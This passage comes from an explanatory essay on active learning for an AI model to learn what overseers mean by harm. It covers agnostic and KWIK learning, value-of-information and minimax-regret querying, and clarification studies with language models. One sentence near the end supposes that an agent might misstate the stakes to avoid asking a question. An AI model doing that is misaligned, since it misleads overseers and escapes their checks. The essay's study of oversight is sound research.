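A single answer is enough to strike out a reading, which makes the method efficient but also fragile. Suppose the right severity threshold is 0.3. The assistant first asks about a message of severity 0.5, and the overseer misreads it and answers "no harm". The assistant strikes out every threshold up to 0.5, including the right one. Even if all later answers are correct, the assistant can only lower its estimate towards 0.5, so it sends every message with a severity between 0.3 and 0.5 and never asks about them again.

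*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) presents a method, A², that avoids this. "Agnostic" means the learner doesn't assume that some reading fits every answer. A² looks for a reading whose error rate is at most ε above η, the error rate of the best reading available. Even the best reading might not match every answer, because overseers slip, because some cases are a matter of chance, or because the right reading is missing. A² treats all of these alike.

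A² also draws questions only from the disagreement region, but it collects a batch of answers before eliminating anything. It uses the batch to calculate an upper and a lower bound on the error rate of each surviving reading. It eliminates a reading only if its lower bound is higher than some other reading's upper bound. Once these eliminations have halved the disagreement region, the next round begins with fresh questions from the smaller region.

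The bounds can be fairly loose because the surviving readings agree outside the region, so their accuracy can differ only inside it. If the region contains 10% of all messages, measuring error rates inside it to within ten percentage points is enough to compare the readings to within one point overall. When η is small enough compared with ε, A² needs only on the order of log(1/ε) answers to learn a threshold, much like the method that assumes perfect answers. For some sets of readings, it can find a nearly optimal one with fewer answers than it would take to measure that reading's error rate to the same precision, so a hospital might have a nearly optimal reading without knowing its error rate as precisely.

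The savings disappear when η is large. Balcan and colleagues cite a proof that every active learner needs, in the worst case, a number of labels on the order of

(η/ε)²

Suppose the answers on a fraction 2η of messages are almost coin flips, leaning slightly towards "harm" or "no harm". Even the best reading is wrong on about half of these, which gives it an error rate of η. To get within ε of that rate, the learner has to detect which way the answers lean when the lean is about ε/η, and this takes about (η/ε)² labels. For a target of one percentage point, ignoring a constant factor, that is about 25 labels if the best reading is wrong 5% of the time, 100 if it is wrong 10% of the time and 900 if it is wrong 30% of the time.

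Balcan and colleagues add that active learners tend to select noisy cases, because searching for a boundary leads them to the cases where answers are least reliable. For harm, these are likely to be the borderline messages on which a tired overseer makes a mistake or two overseers disagree.

The assistant may also never stop asking questions. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* reports that, in the worst case, the number of questions includes an unavoidable part proportional to the number of cases multiplied by η, the error rate of the best reading. If η is 2%, the assistant could keep asking roughly 200 questions per 10,000 messages for as long as it tries to improve.

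### Knows what it knows

An average error rate of 1% may not be good enough if the errors include a message that ruins someone's life. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a stricter standard, called KWIK after the title's initials. A KWIK learner may answer "don't know" and then see the correct answer, but any verdict it gives must be right. If observations are noisy, each verdict must be accurate to within a set tolerance, and the whole run may fail only with a small set probability. There must also be a fixed limit on how many times the learner says "don't know".

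The standard makes no assumption about which cases arrive. An adversary may choose the intended reading and every case, in whatever order is worst for the learner. Li and colleagues wanted this because an agent's own actions can determine which cases it meets next. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes Soviet tanks from American ones. Once the Soviets learn that it is in use, they start disguising their tanks as American, and the cases it sees no longer resemble its training data.

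For a finite set of readings and correct answers, the algorithm is simple. It gives a verdict if all surviving readings agree, and otherwise says "don't know" and strikes out the readings that the answer contradicts. Each "don't know" eliminates at least one reading, so with |*H*| readings there can be at most

|*H*| − 1

of them. The hospital's three readings allow at most two. Li and colleagues' own example is a bar with one troublemaker, who starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups of drinkers, but only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. A learner that doesn't know who they are will say "don't know" at most 89 times before it can predict every fight.

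This is the same strike-out rule that Cohn and colleagues used. As long as the intended reading is in the set and the answers are correct, that reading is never struck out, so any verdict all the remaining readings agree on is right, even for a case unlike any before. The assumption that future cases resemble past ones is needed only to keep the number of questions low. Suppose severity is a whole number from 1 to 100. A learner that chooses its questions finds the threshold with seven questions. If messages arrive in order from mildest to most severe and the threshold is at the top, a KWIK learner has to ask 99 times.

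Forbidding mistakes can require even more questions than that. Suppose a message is harmful only if it meets every condition on an unknown list, drawn from 20 possible conditions. A learner that assumes "no harm" whenever it is unsure will make at most 21 mistakes, each a harmful message that it sends. A KWIK learner sends no harmful messages, but it may have to say "don't know" roughly a thousand times. With *n* conditions, the figures are at most *n* + 1 mistakes and roughly 2^(*n*/2) questions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the extreme case in which a wrong answer carries an infinite penalty and a question a finite one. A hospital might accept that many questions for messages that could kill someone, but it is unlikely to do so for messages that might annoy people.

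Noisy answers also increase the number of questions needed. In the simplest noisy problem that Li and colleagues treat, the learner estimates the probability that a biased coin lands heads. Under their bound, the learner needs at most (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) questions to get within ε of the true probability, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. If the coin represents whether a randomly chosen member of staff would call one particular kind of message harmful, estimating that probability to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 185 answers.

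Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of readings, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few features. A limit of |*H*| − 1 does not help in practice with a neural network, which can represent far more readings than anyone could eliminate one at a time.

### When the right reading is missing

The zero-mistake guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the intended reading is in the set. This assumption would fail if the hospital's staff actually considered a message harmful when it causes bodily injury or breaks a confidence. That reading fits both of the original labels but isn't among the assistant's three.

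| Message | P | I | D | What the staff mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: diagnosis to the daughter | no harm | harm | no harm | harm |
| Case B: prognosis on request | no harm | no harm | harm | no harm |
| Case C: bill for a needless test | no harm | harm | harm | no harm |

The assistant asks about the bill first because that question has the highest score. The staff answer truthfully that it isn't harmful by their standard, which eliminates I and D. Since only P is left, no disagreement remains to prompt another question, and the assistant sends the diagnosis to the daughter without asking. P fits every answer the staff have given, so the assistant has no sign that anything is wrong.

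Changing the order doesn't help. If case A comes first, the answer "harm" leaves only reading I, and the assistant then wrongly holds back the bill. The KWIK algorithm can detect that a reading is missing when the answers eliminate every reading it has. That doesn't happen in any order here, because the assistant stops asking once one reading is left. A random review of unanimous verdicts could show that a reading is missing, because the staff's answer on case A would contradict P and leave no readings.

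Under Li and colleagues' definition, the limit on "don't know" answers has to hold even if the right reading is missing, but the verdicts don't have to be accurate in that case. The hospital would still see the questions stop on schedule, and staff could easily assume the assistant had learned what they meant.

One remedy is to include more readings. If nothing restricts the readings, cases A, B and C allow eight combinations of verdicts, and an assistant that considers all eight has to ask about all three messages. It can't be wrong about them, but it also can't generalise from one to another. Between these extremes, the number of answers that extra readings require depends on whether future cases resemble past ones. If they do, and the right reading is in the set, ln(|*H*|/δ)/ε random labels are sufficient, according to *Binary Classification*, a set of University of Washington lecture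 notes. For an error of 1% and 95% confidence, that is 410 labels with three readings and 991 with a thousand. The KWIK limit, which doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones, rises from 2 to 999. A generous set of readings therefore requires relatively few extra answers in a stable setting, but can require many in a changing one.

Another remedy is to accept that every reading is imperfect. Suppose 4% of the hospital's messages are like case A, 2% like case B and 1% like case C, and the readings are right about the rest. Then P is wrong 4% of the time, I 1% and D 7%. Given enough answers and a small enough ε, A² would keep I rather than eliminate it over one bill. But it would go on misjudging bills, because it is only guaranteed to find a reading close to the best in the set. *Online Learning with Abstention* similarly gives up realizability and instead bounds *regret*, which compares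 the learner's total loss with that of the best alternative in hindsight. A learner can meet such a bound and still make mistakes, including many if all the alternatives are poor.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, keep the KWIK standard but drop realizability by allowing the best available reading to be somewhat wrong. They find that learning can then become much slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels can grow exponentially with the number of features even when the readings are linear rules. If each extra feature doubled the number of labels, 20 more features would multiply it by about a million.

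### New kinds of case

Changes in the hospital's work can undo a guarantee even if the right reading is in the set. Suppose the assistant stopped learning when its error fell below 1% and kept a single reading. That reading is wrong about every letter that reports a genetic test, because such a letter can also reveal something about the patient's relatives. The assistant still met its target because these letters made up only 0.5% of the mail. If the hospital then opens a genetics clinic and these letters become 20% of the mail, the assistant will be wrong about a fifth of what it sends, although its reading hasn't changed.

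The assistant would have done better to keep every reading that survived. If one of them handled genetic letters correctly, the readings would have disagreed on the first letter from the new clinic, and the assistant could have asked. This is a strong reason to keep the version space after training ends, even when the error rate looks low enough. A² offers less protection here because it eliminates readings that do poorly on average on the old mix of messages. If the reading that was right about genetic letters was worse on everything else, A² would already have discarded it.

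In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) have people label cases that arrive after deployment. They distinguish familiar things in unfamiliar conditions, such as noisy photographs of known objects, from things outside the classes the model was trained on. Their method scores each new image by how much its effect on the model's parameters would differ from that of the training data, and people label a limited number of images selected by that score. In tests with small photographs of animals and vehicles as the familiar data, this improved accuracy on noisy versions by 5.82% over the best earlier method and reduced errors in detecting unknown classes by 15.16%.

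The people who label these images can also answer that an image belongs to none of the known classes. Hospital staff could use a similar option to report that a message raises a concern none of the assistant's readings covers, so a single answer could reveal a missing reading. But Bai and colleagues choose their questions from images the model has already encountered in deployment. In a hospital, some letters of a new kind would therefore have gone out before anyone was asked about them.

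## Choosing questions by what the answer is worth

Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a system that uses labelled outcomes to learn what its programmers value and asks them about whatever the labels leave open. It spends the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about elevation differences. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the people in those outcomes need to have brains.

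All of these questions concern real ambiguities, but an even split in a committee doesn't show how much depends on the answer. If every good outcome in the examples happened on a calm day, the committee could split as evenly over windy days as over human-shaped figures without brains. Soares points out that people find it obvious that brains matter more than mountains, but that a system may not.

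The system could instead rank questions by how much the answers would improve what it does.

### The value of one answer

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to act with an answer than without it, before accounting for the burden of asking. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the idea in a 1961 book on statistical decisions. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use it to decide when a language model should ask its user a question.

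Let *U*(*h*, *a*) be how good action *a* is if reading *h* is correct, and let *w*ₕ be the weight of that reading. If the agent acts now, it picks the action with the best average result, which is worth

*V*(*w*) = the largest value, over all actions *a*, of Σ *w*ₕ *U*(*h*, *a*)

An answer *y* changes the weights to *w*ʸ, and the agent can then choose again. The value of question *q* is the average over its possible answers, minus what acting now is worth:

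VoI(*q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) *V*(*w*ʸ) − *V*(*w*)

The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, as long as that result is above zero. Otherwise, it acts without asking. A question has no value if no possible answer would change what the agent does. For example, a system that would make the same plans in any wind has no reason to ask about wind, even if its readings are evenly split.

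In the hospital, the assistant can send each message or hold it back. Suppose holding a message back is worth 0, and sending it brings a benefit if it is harmless and a loss if it is harmful. Like the weights, these values are made up.

| Message | Chance of harm | Benefit if harmless | Loss if harmful | Worth of acting now | Worth with an answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: diagnosis to the daughter | 0.3 | 2 | 20 | 0 (hold back) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
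| Case B: prognosis on request | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 7 (send) | 8 | 1.0 |
| Case C: bill for a needless test | 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 0 (hold back) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sending the diagnosis now would be worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 20, or −4.6, so the assistant would hold it back and get 0. If it asks first, there is a 70% chance that the overseer says "no harm" and the assistant gains 2, so asking is worth 1.4. Without an answer, the assistant would send the prognosis, because sending it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 7. An answer would let it avoid the 20% chance of losing 5, so asking is worth 1.0.

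The bill came first under vote entropy, because the readings split evenly over it, and here it comes last. It has the largest possible loss, but the assistant would hold it back anyway, so an answer can only recover the small benefit of sending it. Raising the loss from 30 to 3,000 would change nothing. For a single message with a chance of harm *p*, the value of asking is the smaller of two amounts:

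*p* × loss, or (1 − *p*) × benefit

The assistant risks the first amount if it plans to send the message and gives up the second if it plans to hold it back. This assumes that holding the message back does no harm. If the message warned a patient about a recalled drug, holding it back could injure her, and an answer could be worth far more.

Checking the blurred prescription also has value under the formula, even though that question had an information gain of zero. With a 50% chance of harm and the same benefit and loss as case A, checking is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, the same as asking about the prognosis.

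### Answers that apply to other cases

So far we have treated each message separately, but an answer about one also changes the weights the assistant uses for the others. Suppose each of the three cases will arise once and all of them can wait for the answer. Without any answer, the assistant sends only the prognosis and expects a value of 7.

If the overseer says the bill is harmful, the weights become 0.6 for I and 0.4 for D. The assistant holds back the bill and the diagnosis and sends the prognosis, now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4. If the overseer says the bill is harmless, only P remains, and the assistant sends all three messages for a total of 13. Each answer has a probability of one half, so the average is 8.5, 1.5 more than the assistant expected before it asked.

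| Question | Total if "harm" | Total if "no harm" | Average | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10 | 7.71 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Case B | 2 | 10 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Case C | 4 | 13 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

The bill narrowly ranks first again because an answer of "no harm" would settle all three cases. The ranking also depends on which messages the hospital expects to send. If it expects ten like case A for every one like B or C, the values become 14 for A, 10.5 for C and 5 for B. To choose the most valuable questions, a system therefore needs a forecast of its future decisions as well as a set of readings.

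### One step or several

These *one-step* calculations assume that the assistant acts as soon as it has one answer, so they can undervalue a question whose main use is to prepare for another.

Suppose each question subtracts 1.6 from the total. The best single question adds only 1.5 to the expected total, so an assistant that looks one step ahead asks nothing and expects 7. A better plan is to ask about the bill first and stop if the answer is "no harm". If the answer is "harm", the assistant asks about the diagnosis, which settles whether I or D is correct and raises the expected total from 4 to 6.8. Over both branches, the plan yields 9.9 before the deduction for questions and uses 1.5 questions on average. Subtracting 2.4 for those questions leaves 7.5, compared with 7 for not asking. Finding this plan takes a *look-ahead* calculation, which values a question partly by the questions that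 could follow it.

*A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) describes asking questions as a decision process. The state is what the learner knows so far, each possible question is an action, and an answer moves the learner to a new state of knowledge. In principle, a system can then plan a sequence of questions by working backwards from the possible end states.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives an example in which looking only one step ahead fails. A robot has to turn off a switch, and it may change a feature of the building only if its user permits it. Each of the two routes to the switch requires changing two features: one that both routes share, say a door, and one found only on that route, say a carpet on one and a box on the other. The robot puts the chance of permission at 0.5 for the door and 0.6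 for each of the others. Because each route needs two permissions, no single answer is enough to let the robot take either one. A one-step calculation therefore gives every question a value of zero, and the robot never asks.

A robot that must keep asking until it finds a safe route or establishes that there is none can still ask in a poor order. One simple rule is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be permitted. Under this rule, the robot here would start with the carpet or the box and need 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the door takes only 1.7 on average, because a refusal there rules out both routes.

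The computation needed for exact look-ahead grows quickly. Each feature is permitted, forbidden or still unknown, so *n* features that matter to the plan give up to 3ⁿ states of knowledge. Ten features give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. When Zhang and colleagues placed 14 carpets on a small simulated floor, the exact method took about 41 seconds to choose each question. Using language makes the problem harder because neither the questions nor the answers come from a short list.

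They also tried two shortcuts, which choose one question at a time and score it by how much it helps to reach a final conclusion. A permission counts for more if it helps to open a route, and a refusal counts for more if it helps to prove that every route is blocked. Both shortcuts came close to the smallest possible number of questions with far less computation. A hospital could likewise give the assistant credit for an answer that brings it closer to settling a whole class of messages, even if the answer doesn't settle any message yet.

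### Choosing without weights

The value of information depends on the weights, and often nobody knows what they should be. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) choose questions without using weights.

They start from *regret*, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for whichever reading turns out to be correct. In the hospital, sending only the prognosis has a regret of 3 if P is correct, because the assistant could have sent the other two messages as well. The regret is 0 under I and 7 under D, where the prognosis does harm. The plan's maximum regret is therefore 7. If the assistant has to decide outright about each message, no other plan has a smaller maximum, so this is the *minimax regret* plan.

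The assistant can choose its question by the same standard, asking the one whose least helpful answer leaves the smallest maximum regret. That maximum is 3 for a question about the prognosis, 5 for one about the diagnosis and 7 for one about the bill. The assistant therefore asks about the prognosis, which did not come first in any of the other rankings. Without further guidance, it would send the prognosis message and hold back the others, so its worst mistake would be about the prognosis.

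Regan and Boutilier apply the idea to a *Markov decision process*, a model of a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the chances of what happens next. A *reward* is a number for how good it is to take a given action in a given state. The system knows only a range for each reward. Write *R* for the set of all rewards within those ranges, *V*(π, *r*) for what plan π is worth if the rewards are *r*, and *V*\*(*r*) for what the best plan is worth. The system picks the plan π that achieves

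min over π of max over *r* in *R* of [ *V*\*(*r*) − *V*(π, *r*) ]

It then asks yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least *b*?", where *b* is the middle of the range, so either answer halves the range.

One study compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about, where each reward is for taking a particular action in a particular state. The first always picks the reward with the widest range of possible values. The second multiplies each range by how often the current plan takes that action in that state, or by how often the plan that would beat it in the worst case does, whichever is higher, and picks the reward with the largest result. On 20 random problems with 50 rewards each, the second method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. It used no questions on most of the rewards and up to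 eight on a few of them.

By the end, asking about the widest range had reduced the combined width of all the ranges to 15.6% of its starting value, while the better method had reduced it only to 67.8%. It still found better plans, because most of the uncertainty it left about the rewards could not have changed the plan.

They also tested a problem in which two computer servers share a limited supply of resources. It has 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. After 200 questions, regret had fallen almost to zero. On average the system had asked about only 106.5 different pairs, or 12% of them. A comparison method looked for the plan with the best worst-case result, a more cautious standard than regret, and its questions covered just over 68%. (In the hospital, that standard would have the assistant send nothing, since each message does harm under some reading.)

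All the answers in these experiments were correct. The exact calculation was feasible only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier used an approximation for the server problem, and each calculation took under three seconds.

Dropping the weights also has a drawback when the readings concern harm, because every reading still on the list counts in full, however far-fetched. If the designers left in a reading under which any message sent on a windy day does enormous harm, that reading would determine the worst case, and the assistant would first ask whether it was windy. Somebody still has to decide which readings are too implausible to keep, which is a cruder way of assigning weights.

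### Asking which side effects a user minds

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies regret to harm that an agent causes as a side effect of its task. In its example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would dirty. The other routes require opening a closed door, and some also require moving a box that may contain something fragile. The user has said nothing about the carpet, the door or the box.

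The robot sorts the features of the building into those it may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know about. It treats the unknown ones as forbidden until the user says otherwise. To avoid asking about all of them, it first works out which could affect its plans:

1. It plans the best route as if the user minded nothing, and notes what that route changes.
2. It forbids some of the noted features, plans again, and notes anything new that the new route changes.
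3. It continues until it has covered every combination of noted features and nothing new appears.

In the example, this leaves the carpet, one door and two boxes. A third box and another door are excluded because no set of answers would lead the robot to touch them. The robot can also shorten the search by skipping 11 of the 16 combinations, because it can infer their results from earlier plans.

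The robot may then interrupt the user once, to ask about at most *k* features. For each possible query, it calculates how much worse that query would be than the best alternative of the same size, under the user preferences that make the difference largest. It asks the query with the smallest worst-case difference.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets each. A simpler method, which adds features to the query one at a time, often did as well when *k* was small. When *k* was close to ten, almost any query was good. The method's advantage was clearest at values of *k* in between, and largest with four features per query and all ten carpets relevant.

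In another version, the user might let the robot open the door as long as the robot closed it afterwards. The simpler method used both its questions on the door, asking whether the robot could open it and whether it had to close it afterwards. The minimax-regret method asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes one extra step and there was little to gain from learning whether that step was necessary.

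Under the rule about unknown features, the robot changes only what it has permission to change, so a badly chosen question can leave it with a slow route but can't lead it to dirty a carpet that the user wanted clean. Designers can therefore use rough approximations to choose questions without making the robot less safe. This guarantee covers only the features in the robot's description of the building, so the robot may let the cat out if the description omits it.

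### Language models that decide when to ask

Most requests to a language model don't come with a list of states and rewards, so Dong and colleagues have the model estimate most of the formula's inputs. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts the likely answers to several possible questions, and revises the probabilities after each imagined answer. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds a fixed penalty for asking.

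They tested the value calculation on flight booking, online shopping and two guessing games. A correct guess among 100 animals was worth 1 point, and a correct diagnosis among 15 diseases was worth 10. With the value calculation, GPT-4.1 got 78% of the diagnoses right after about eight questions. When it instead asked questions until it reported 90% confidence, it got 65% right after about six and a half. In one conversation, the model stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis under the confidence rule, but continued to the thirteenth question under the value calculation.

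Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question and lost by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10. At 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while the best policy, never asking, scored 0. An agent that accurately estimates the value of its questions should on average do no worse than one that never asks, so this loss suggests that the model overestimated that value.

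The same formula can account for corrections. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares asking first with acting first and letting the user object. If objecting is easy and would reveal as much as an answer, the assistant can go ahead without asking. Of the methods compared, only the paper's own needed fewer questions and corrections combined once users could correct it. Its assistant would have less reason to go ahead in case A, because the father's objection would come after his daughter had read the diagnosis.

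Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared choosing questions by the value of information with choosing them to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were almost as accurate as theirs, but with GPT-5.4-mini those methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. In a simulated kitchen, an assistant using their method cooked for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it had no examples from, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

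Giving a model more time to reason did not replace the calculation. With reasoning effort set above low, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the model spent the extra effort on composing a better answer rather than on considering whether it needed to ask.

Language models simulated the users in these tests. In a check on the factual questions, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The assistant also looks only one step ahead, a limitation Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge.

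### When the estimates are wrong

Dong and colleagues set the stakes themselves, valuing a diagnosis ten times as highly as an animal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model score how well each possible action would serve the user. A hospital assistant would have to get its stakes in one of these ways, and neither is reliable for a kind of harm nobody has considered.

Suppose the assistant sets the loss from a breach of confidence at 2 instead of 20. It then expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.8, from sending the diagnosis to the daughter, so it plans to send it and values an answer at only 0.6. If asking carries a penalty of 1, it sends the message without asking. Under the original figures, sending leads to an average loss of 4.6. The assistant makes the same mistake if it has the right loss but gives reading I a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.3, because only the product of weight and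 loss enters the calculation. If no reading on its list treats the disclosure as harmful, it calculates that asking is worth nothing.

Overestimating the loss does less damage than underestimating it. At a loss of 200, the assistant still holds the diagnosis back and values the answer at 1.4. Designers who are unsure about a loss therefore have some reason to set it high, though the assistant will then hold back more harmless messages whenever the answer isn't worth the effort of asking.

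With new kinds of harm, the estimates could easily be too low. Labels of "harmful" and "harmless" don't record how harmful a message was, so they give the assistant no basis for the figure of 20, which is part of what it is trying to learn. Its probabilities may also be poor. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, the task with the highest stakes. Separately, an agent might misstate the stakes to avoid a question.

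The hospital could guard against low estimates with the rule from the 2018 robot study, under which the assistant treats every ambiguous message as harmful until an overseer clears it. Underestimating a loss would then only put a question in the wrong place in the queue. But the rule would also hold back case B, the prognosis the patient asked for, which the assistant would otherwise send immediately. If no overseer is free to answer, the patient doesn't get his prognosis, and the hospital gives up an expected benefit of 7.

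## Putting the question in a form people can answer

An answer is useful only if the overseer understands the question and the answer bears on what the system needs to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2016 problem statement, pointed out that a system could ask many questions, get a true answer to each, and never learn what its users meant.

### Grey pictures

His example builds on the tank fable. Brightness is a much simpler concept than "tank", so a network would probably learn it first. Suppose the network then searches for cases near its boundary and shows the user fields of random pixels, brighter than the cloudy photographs and dimmer than the sunny ones. The user has no idea what is going on and sees no tanks, so he answers "not a tank" every time. The network learns to count a picture as a tank only if it is quite sunny.

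If the brightest cloudy photograph scores 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and the dimmest sunny one scores 0.6, five such questions, each halving the gap, locate the network's threshold to within 1% of the scale. The network still classifies a photograph of a tank under a cloud as having no tank, and none of the user's answers contradict that.

Yudkowsky suggests that choosing between concepts may be a different problem from refining the boundary of one. A learner that refines a boundary assumes its basic concept is right and tries to find where it stops applying. A person looking at the same photographs might notice that they could be examples of tanks, sunny days or bright pictures, and ask which was meant. She could also ask by drawing a tank under a cloud, if that were easier than talking.

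How much harm the grey pictures do depends on whether the network still gives any weight to the concept "tank". Suppose it gives "tank" a weight of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over the possible brightness thresholds. At first, a grey field has a higher expected information gain than a tank under a cloud, 0.99 bits against 0.47. But the "tank" reading predicts each answer of "not a tank" with certainty, while the brightness readings as a group give it only even odds. After three such answers, the weight of "tank" has risen to 0.47, and the tank under a cloud becomes the better question. When a person answers that it is a tank, that rules out every brightness threshold. A network that has dropped "tank" completely would never come to prefer that question.

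### Would a capable system make this mistake?

One reply to Yudkowsky is that even a moderately sophisticated reasoner could infer what was going on and predict what a person would say about a new picture with two proposed labels. On this view, the difficulty lies in the system's motivation. Designers need to build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems reason, especially about when to ask for clarification.

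However, the system may still be learning what it needs to know to make such predictions. If it uses induction to learn what a user is and what users want, it can't assume it already knows these things whenever it draws a basic conclusion from examples. It can use easier conclusions to guide harder ones, but designers would have to think carefully about how this bootstrapping works and how far to trust the most basic conclusions.

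Later evidence supports the part of the reply about capability. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) studied pretrained models, which learn from a large general dataset before they see the task. When these models chose which examples to have labeled based on their own uncertainty, they needed up to five times fewer labels. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. The pretrained models chose examples that helped distinguish between the possible tasks, such as objects against unusual backgrounds. Their internal representations also separated attributes such as object and background much more clearly, which may explain the difference.

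So the grey pictures may mostly be a problem for learners that start with no prior knowledge. Lack of motivation to ask is still a problem for learners that know more. In the tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini presumably knew a lot about what people tend to want, yet it asked very few questions when it had more time to reason.

### Classifiers that have to differ

A committee gives no protection if all its members rely on brightness, and networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs in which every waterbird was on water and every land bird on land. They measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned the background. Their method, which trains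 two classifiers to differ, scored 82.4%.

The obvious way to make two classifiers differ is to reward them for disagreeing on new, unlabelled pictures. But a classifier that always gave the opposite verdict would disagree everywhere and still rely on the same feature. Lee and colleagues therefore train the two verdicts, *y*₁ and *y*₂, to be statistically independent on the new pictures, by minimizing

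KL( *p*(*y*₁, *y*₂) ‖ *p*(*y*₁) *p*(*y*₂) )

This quantity measures how far the two verdicts are from being independent. It is zero when knowing one verdict doesn't help predict the other, as with animal and background when cows and camels are equally common on grass and sand. An optional term stops a classifier from giving every new picture the same label.

A person then has to choose between the classifiers, and can do so by labelling new cases or by looking at what each classifier relies on. In one test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and each half alone predicted the training label perfectly. A single well-chosen label was enough to find the better classifier. Lee and colleagues also showed that software could highlight the part of a training image each classifier used. One used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so anyone who knew that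 the vehicle mattered could choose without labelling anything.

The method has uneven results when the coincidence is only partial. On photographs of faces, it scored 55.0% on the worst group, while an established method scored 81.1% when its designers could tune it with group labels and 40.6% when they could not. Independence also doesn't guarantee that the second concept is one anybody would mean. Two classifiers trained on the hospital's messages might separate injury from consent, or injury from message length.

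### Five ways to ask about one message

Once the assistant has found a split, it can put the question in several forms. The table applies five of them to case A, the diagnosis disclosed to the daughter without her father's permission.

| Form | Question | What the overseer has to know | What the answer rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real case | Is it harmful to send this message? | The facts of the case | "Harm" rules out P and D; "no harm" rules out I |
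| Comparison | Which is worse, this message or the prognosis in case B? | Both cases, and how bad each is | "This one" leaves only I, "the prognosis" only D, "about equal" only P |
| Invented case | What if the father found out and was upset? | How to judge facts she only reads about | "Harm" rules out P; "no harm" rules out I and D |
| Feature | Does the missing permission make it harmful? | The reasons for her own verdict | "Yes" rules out P and D; "no" rules out I |
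| Rule | Does "harm" mean injury, a setback to interests without consent, or injury and distress? | A definition that holds for cases she has never seen | Every reading except the one she picks |

With the same weights as before, and if overseers make no mistakes in answering, the verdict on the real case and the question about the feature each provide 0.88 bits of information. The invented case provides 1.00 bit, and the comparison and the rule each provide 1.49 bits because they have three possible answers. If the assistant removes "about equal" from the comparison, an overseer who holds reading P has to pick at random, and the comparison provides only 0.49 bits.

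These figures overstate how well the last form works. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues note that people are good at complex judgements but often struggle to state the features or logic behind them. The list of rules may also lack the right one. Staff who consider a message harmful if it injures someone or breaks a confidence would find no correct option on the assistant's list, and a busy staff member might pick P as the closest. An open question, such as "what could make a message like this harmful?", lets them mention confidentiality.

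A comparison has a different weakness, because it ranks two cases without showing where harm begins. An overseer may find one message worse than another even if she thinks neither is harmful. A simple verdict on whether a real message is harmful provides less information, but it is the easiest for her to give and also settles what to do with the message.

The assistant can infer an overseer's reasons without asking for them. It can ask her to judge invented cases, changing one fact at a time. If she calls the disclosure harmful as it stands but harmless once the father has given permission, then permission matters to her verdict, whatever reason she would have given.

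Language models can write such questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, 2023), models interviewed people about email validation, content recommendation and moral reasoning, for instance by asking open-ended questions or making up informative edge cases. The responses were often more informative than prompts or labels that people wrote. People said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of. In the hospital, one such consideration might be the missing reading. However, a question's wording can also steer people towards an answer.

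### Judging behaviour that never happened

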